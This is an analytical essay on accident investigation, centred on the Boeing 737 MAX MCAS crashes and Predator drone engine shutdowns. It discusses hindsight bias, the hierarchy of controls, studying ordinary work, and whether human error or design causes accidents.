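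KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. But Boeing confirmed it had simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the false sensor reading that caused it. Its test pilots therefore never had to deal with the movement while the column shook and alerts appeared.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. In that time MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees, or 0.27 degrees a second, so the full movement takes:

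2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds

On the morning flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds in total, until he used the electric trim switch.

His reaction was reasonable. Barshi and colleagues explain that if the autopilot trims the nose down, pulling back on the column operates a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor. Boeing had this switch disabled whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to push the nose down when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back could therefore stop the trim or fail to, depending on which system was moving it, and the pilot could not tell which. Barshi and colleagues argue that designers could have found this problem with a formal model of the trim system, much as the table of states can be used to find the fault in Degani's cruise control.

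Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They judged this no worse than a single activation because they assumed the pilots would undo each movement with the trim switch. The captain of the morning flight did this through 21 activations, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning it. The first officer did not trim enough, and the force on the column rose to 103 pounds. Certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds, even briefly and with both hands available.

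### Knowing how the flight ended

People who know what happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a historical conflict and telling some of them how it ended. Those who were told the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

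The evening captain's log entry is easy to judge in this way. A reader who knows about the sensor can see that the shaking column was a vital clue. The captain thought the shaking was a result of the airspeed problem he had already reported, so he had no reason to think that leaving it out would hide a separate fault. KNKT still found that he had broken the rule requiring crews to report all known or suspected defects. His explanation doesn't remove that duty, but it suggests a better remedy than telling captains to be thorough. Questions could be added to the log about whether any warning had sounded and whether the crew had switched anything off.

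An investigator can also reduce hindsight bias by comparing a decision with what other people did in similar circumstances. KNKT did this for the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta. Boeing had records of 30 flights from 2001 to 2018 on which the column shook. Crews turned back on 21, diverted on three and continued on five, and the decision on the remaining flight was unknown. Continuing was therefore uncommon before anyone knew about the crash, and KNKT considered it highly unusual for a crew that also had a runaway stabilizer. None of the three checklists the captain used told him to land at the nearest suitable airport.

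Dekker criticised the phrase "lost situation awareness" as circular. It also encourages hindsight, because it labels what the crew did not know without explaining why they did not know it. KNKT avoids this problem by saying that the missing sensor alert reduced the crew's situation awareness. This explanation identifies what information the crew lacked and why.

Johnsen and Park are less consistent. They call loss of situation awareness an important root cause of accidents, but also quote the view that blaming an operator for losing it points to underlying design flaws. That view is a useful reason to examine the design, but it goes too far as a general rule. The Uber operator at Tempe was unaware of what was in front of the car partly because she was looking down, although the design of her job made this more likely.

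### Why the bulletin was not enough

About a week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, telling crews to use the existing runaway stabilizer procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration made this mandatory with an emergency directive. Boeing did not name MCAS in the bulletin but described it to airlines a few days later. The regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. A congressional committee revealed the estimate in 2019.

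On 10 March 2019, before that correction was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had read 74.5 degrees when the right one read 15.3.

According to Barshi and colleagues, this crew supposedly knew about MCAS. The preliminary findings summarised by KNKT show that they cut the power to the trim motor, as the bulletin instructed. They then found they could not trim by hand. The engines were still near take-off power, and at high speed the force of the air on the stabilizer can make the hand wheel too heavy to turn. The recorder shows four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabilizer. One command had no effect while the power was off, but a later one moved the stabilizer after the power came back on.

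So the crew had to do more than know the procedure. They had to recognise the fault while the column shook, cut the power before the trim had moved too far, and keep the speed low enough to turn the wheel. The evening crew over Indonesia had managed this with help from a third pilot. Their success showed that the procedure could work, but not how often an ordinary crew would succeed with it. KNKT criticised Boeing for relying on pilots to remember the procedure. The pilots' conversion training for the MAX had not covered it again, and nothing in the cockpit linked a false sensor reading to the runaway stabilizer checklist.

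### Ranking the remedies

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how well they usually work. Removing a hazard comes first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls such as procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Measures near the top tend to work better because they rely less on people doing the right thing at the right moment. Johnsen and Park cite a 2022 systematic review by Dyreborg and colleagues that supports the ranking, although the review covered accidents at work rather than automation surprises.

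Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX after the Ethiopian crash. In November 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed it to fly again with new software, revised checklists and simulator training for pilots. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this check alone should have prevented both crashes. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the column.

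| Measure | Level in the hierarchy | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Change the aircraft so that it does not need MCAS (not adopted) | Removal or substitution | An acceptable alternative |
| Compare two sensors | Engineering | The sensors not giving similar false readings |
| Limit MCAS's power and repetition | Engineering | Pilots pulling back on the column |
| Display the sensor alert on every MAX | Engineering | Crews and engineers understanding the alert |
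| Train pilots in a simulator | Administrative | Pilots remembering the training under stress |
| Revise the checklists | Administrative | Crews choosing the right one in time |
| Send the 2018 bulletin | Administrative | Pilots recognising the fault and acting quickly |

Johnsen and Park count alarms as engineering controls, which overrates them. An alarm warns people of a hazard, but they still have to deal with it, so it is more like a procedure than a device that switches MCAS off. The ranking should also not be the only consideration, because a bulletin can reach every crew within days, while new software takes months to design and test. Sending the bulletin first was sensible, but it was a mistake to treat it as sufficient protection while the aircraft kept carrying passengers.

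### What a sensemaking analysis adds

An investigator who uses the data/frame theory asks what explanation the operator held, what supported it and what could have contradicted it. Q. R. Waraich tried to apply the theory to accident reports about military-style drones in a chapter of Johnsen and Porathe's book, but the case study covers only one report, on the loss of a Predator drone in 2016.

Waraich divided the relevant text into 20 passages. Waraich and a retired emergency dispatcher then independently classified each one according to whether the shape, function or settings of a control had caused confusion, or whether the passage was about something else. They agreed on 90% of the passages. Since they would have agreed on 45% by chance, Waraich calculated a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

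κ = (0.90 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.82

Waraich removed irrelevant and disputed passages, which left six. The two of real interest concerned a lost signal and a checklist that the crew had not followed properly, which were the causes given in the original report. A volunteer who operated Predator drones then explained the layout of the controls. The drone had two identical consoles, one for flying and one for the camera. The middle position of one lever shut off the engine's fuel on the flying console but locked the camera's iris on the camera console. When the crew transferred control of the drone to the camera console, its lever was in the middle position, and the engine stopped.

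This is a mode error built into a single lever, and finding it was more useful than concluding that the crew had skipped a checklist. But it is hard to credit the data/frame theory with the discovery. The decisive information came from someone who knew the console, and the high kappa shows only that two people classified the text similarly. Waraich did not ask other analysts to study the report without the theory, so we don't know whether they would also have found the problem with the lever.

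Investigators had found the same hazard years earlier. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a Predator B that crashed within 100 yards of a house in Arizona in 2006. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control without matching the levers, and the fuel valve closed. The engine of a similar drone flown by the US Coast Guard had stopped the same way in 2004, but the crew restarted it.

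The 2006 case better shows what a sensemaking analysis can offer. The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why. The second console's flight display was not on, and the system used one tone for every fault, so a frozen console and a stopped engine looked much alike. Having just dealt with one frozen console, he found it hard to tell whether the second had frozen too. The NTSB judged that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure. The difficulty of telling the two faults apart explains why he could not correct the mistake, which the missed checklist does not explain. The NTSB reached this explanation without using the theory's terms, which suggests that asking the questions matters more than using the terms.

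### Do accidents come from people or from design?

The NTSB listed the pilot's failure to use the checklist first among the probable causes, but it recommended changes to the drone's design. A researcher who classified crashes only by probable cause would record this one as human error, but might record it as a design problem if they used the recommendations instead. Many of the percentages in this field depend on choices like this.

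In a 2021 study cited by Johnsen and Park, Krzysztof Wróbel looked for the origin of the popular claim that human error causes 80% of accidents at sea and found no scientific basis for it. The claim persists because authors repeat it. For example, the introduction to Johnsen and Porathe's 2021 book states that research attributes more than 80% of accidents and incidents at sea to human errors and related factors.

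Johnsen and Park prefer an estimate that poor design causes 40 to 50% of accidents. They take it from Kinnersley and Roelen's 2007 study of design and accidents and a 2016 study of major accidents by Moura and colleagues. These studies are better evidence than a figure of unknown origin, but both depend on what investigators chose to look for, and Johnsen and Park acknowledge that the quality of investigations varies greatly. They also mention a discussion in which Johnsen and the design expert Don Norman started from the assumption that design causes 80% of accidents. This figure has no data behind it, so it deserves no more weight than the one for human error.

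Waraich lists four drone studies that found human factors in 50%, 60%, 61% and 69% of accidents, and attributes the range to their different classification schemes, though they may also have covered different accidents. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* examines 60 reports of drones that went out of control. Design and manufacturing errors were the leading cause, at 34%.

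The percentages don't necessarily conflict, because one accident can have both kinds of cause. If human error contributed to 80% of a set of accidents and design to 45%, at least 25% must have involved both (80 + 45 − 100). The Lion Air crash would count towards both figures. Knowing the split would not help an engineer much, since a human error can have an engineering remedy. For example, blocking the transfer of control of a drone until the levers match would protect it from a pilot who forgets the checklist.

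### Studying ordinary work

Accident investigators usually study a failure in great detail, but they may not know whether the same actions are common when nothing goes wrong. Suppose they find that a crew skipped a checklist. If other crews nearly always follow it, the investigators need to explain why this crew didn't. If most crews work from memory, the airline's procedure does not match the job, and retraining one crew will change very little.

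Safety researchers call this the difference between work as imagined and work as done. They study it by interviewing people, watching them and asking them to explain their shortcuts. Johnsen and Park describe a project to design a ship's bridge in which researchers also tracked where crew members looked. Many airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record the problems crews meet and how they handle them, on the understanding that nobody will punish the crew.

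Boeing's assumption about trim is an example of work as imagined. Observers on normal flights could not have tested it, because crews rarely see a runaway stabilizer. But Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them the false sensor reading without warning and recorded how long they took to respond. The evening flight offered similar evidence. Its crew was capable, but the captain cut power to the stabilizer motor only after three unwanted movements and with a third pilot's help.

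Studying normal work also has weaknesses. People may follow procedures more carefully when someone is watching, and a dangerous combination of faults might not occur in thousands of observed flights. An accident investigation can uncover that combination, while observing ordinary work can show how often each part of it occurs. An airline that used both would be less likely to mistake a common shortcut for the unique cause of a crash.

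### Do recommendations prevent the next accident?

Accepting a recommendation does not guarantee that an organisation will carry it out well or that the change will make anyone safer. The NTSB has reported for years that recipients act acceptably on about four in five of its recommendations. That is encouraging, but investigators may avoid recommendations they expect companies to reject, and the figure does not measure how many accidents the changes prevented.

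The drone lever is a discouraging case. After the 2006 crash, someone proposed a change that would prevent transfers when the levers disagreed. The NTSB could not assess the change's progress because the operator and the manufacturer had not released the details. Ten years after the crash, another Predator lost its engine through a lever with the same two functions. The NTSB had addressed its advice to the US border agency, and that advice alone could not change drones that belonged to someone else.

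After KNKT published its report, Boeing said it was addressing the recommendations, in a statement reproduced in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. That promise is weak evidence of a safer system, but the redesign that followed is much stronger evidence. The MAX had two fatal MCAS crashes in its first 22 months of service. Airlines then flew a much larger fleet of the redesigned aircraft from late 2020 to the end of 2024 without another fatal MCAS crash.

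The software, alerts, checklists and training all changed together, so this record cannot show which change mattered most. The sensor comparison probably contributed most, since it acts before the pilots have anything to diagnose. Airlines could test this by counting how often the sensors disagree in flight and recording what MCAS and the crew do each time. Sensor disagreements are far more common than crashes, so airlines would discover a weak remedy much sooner.
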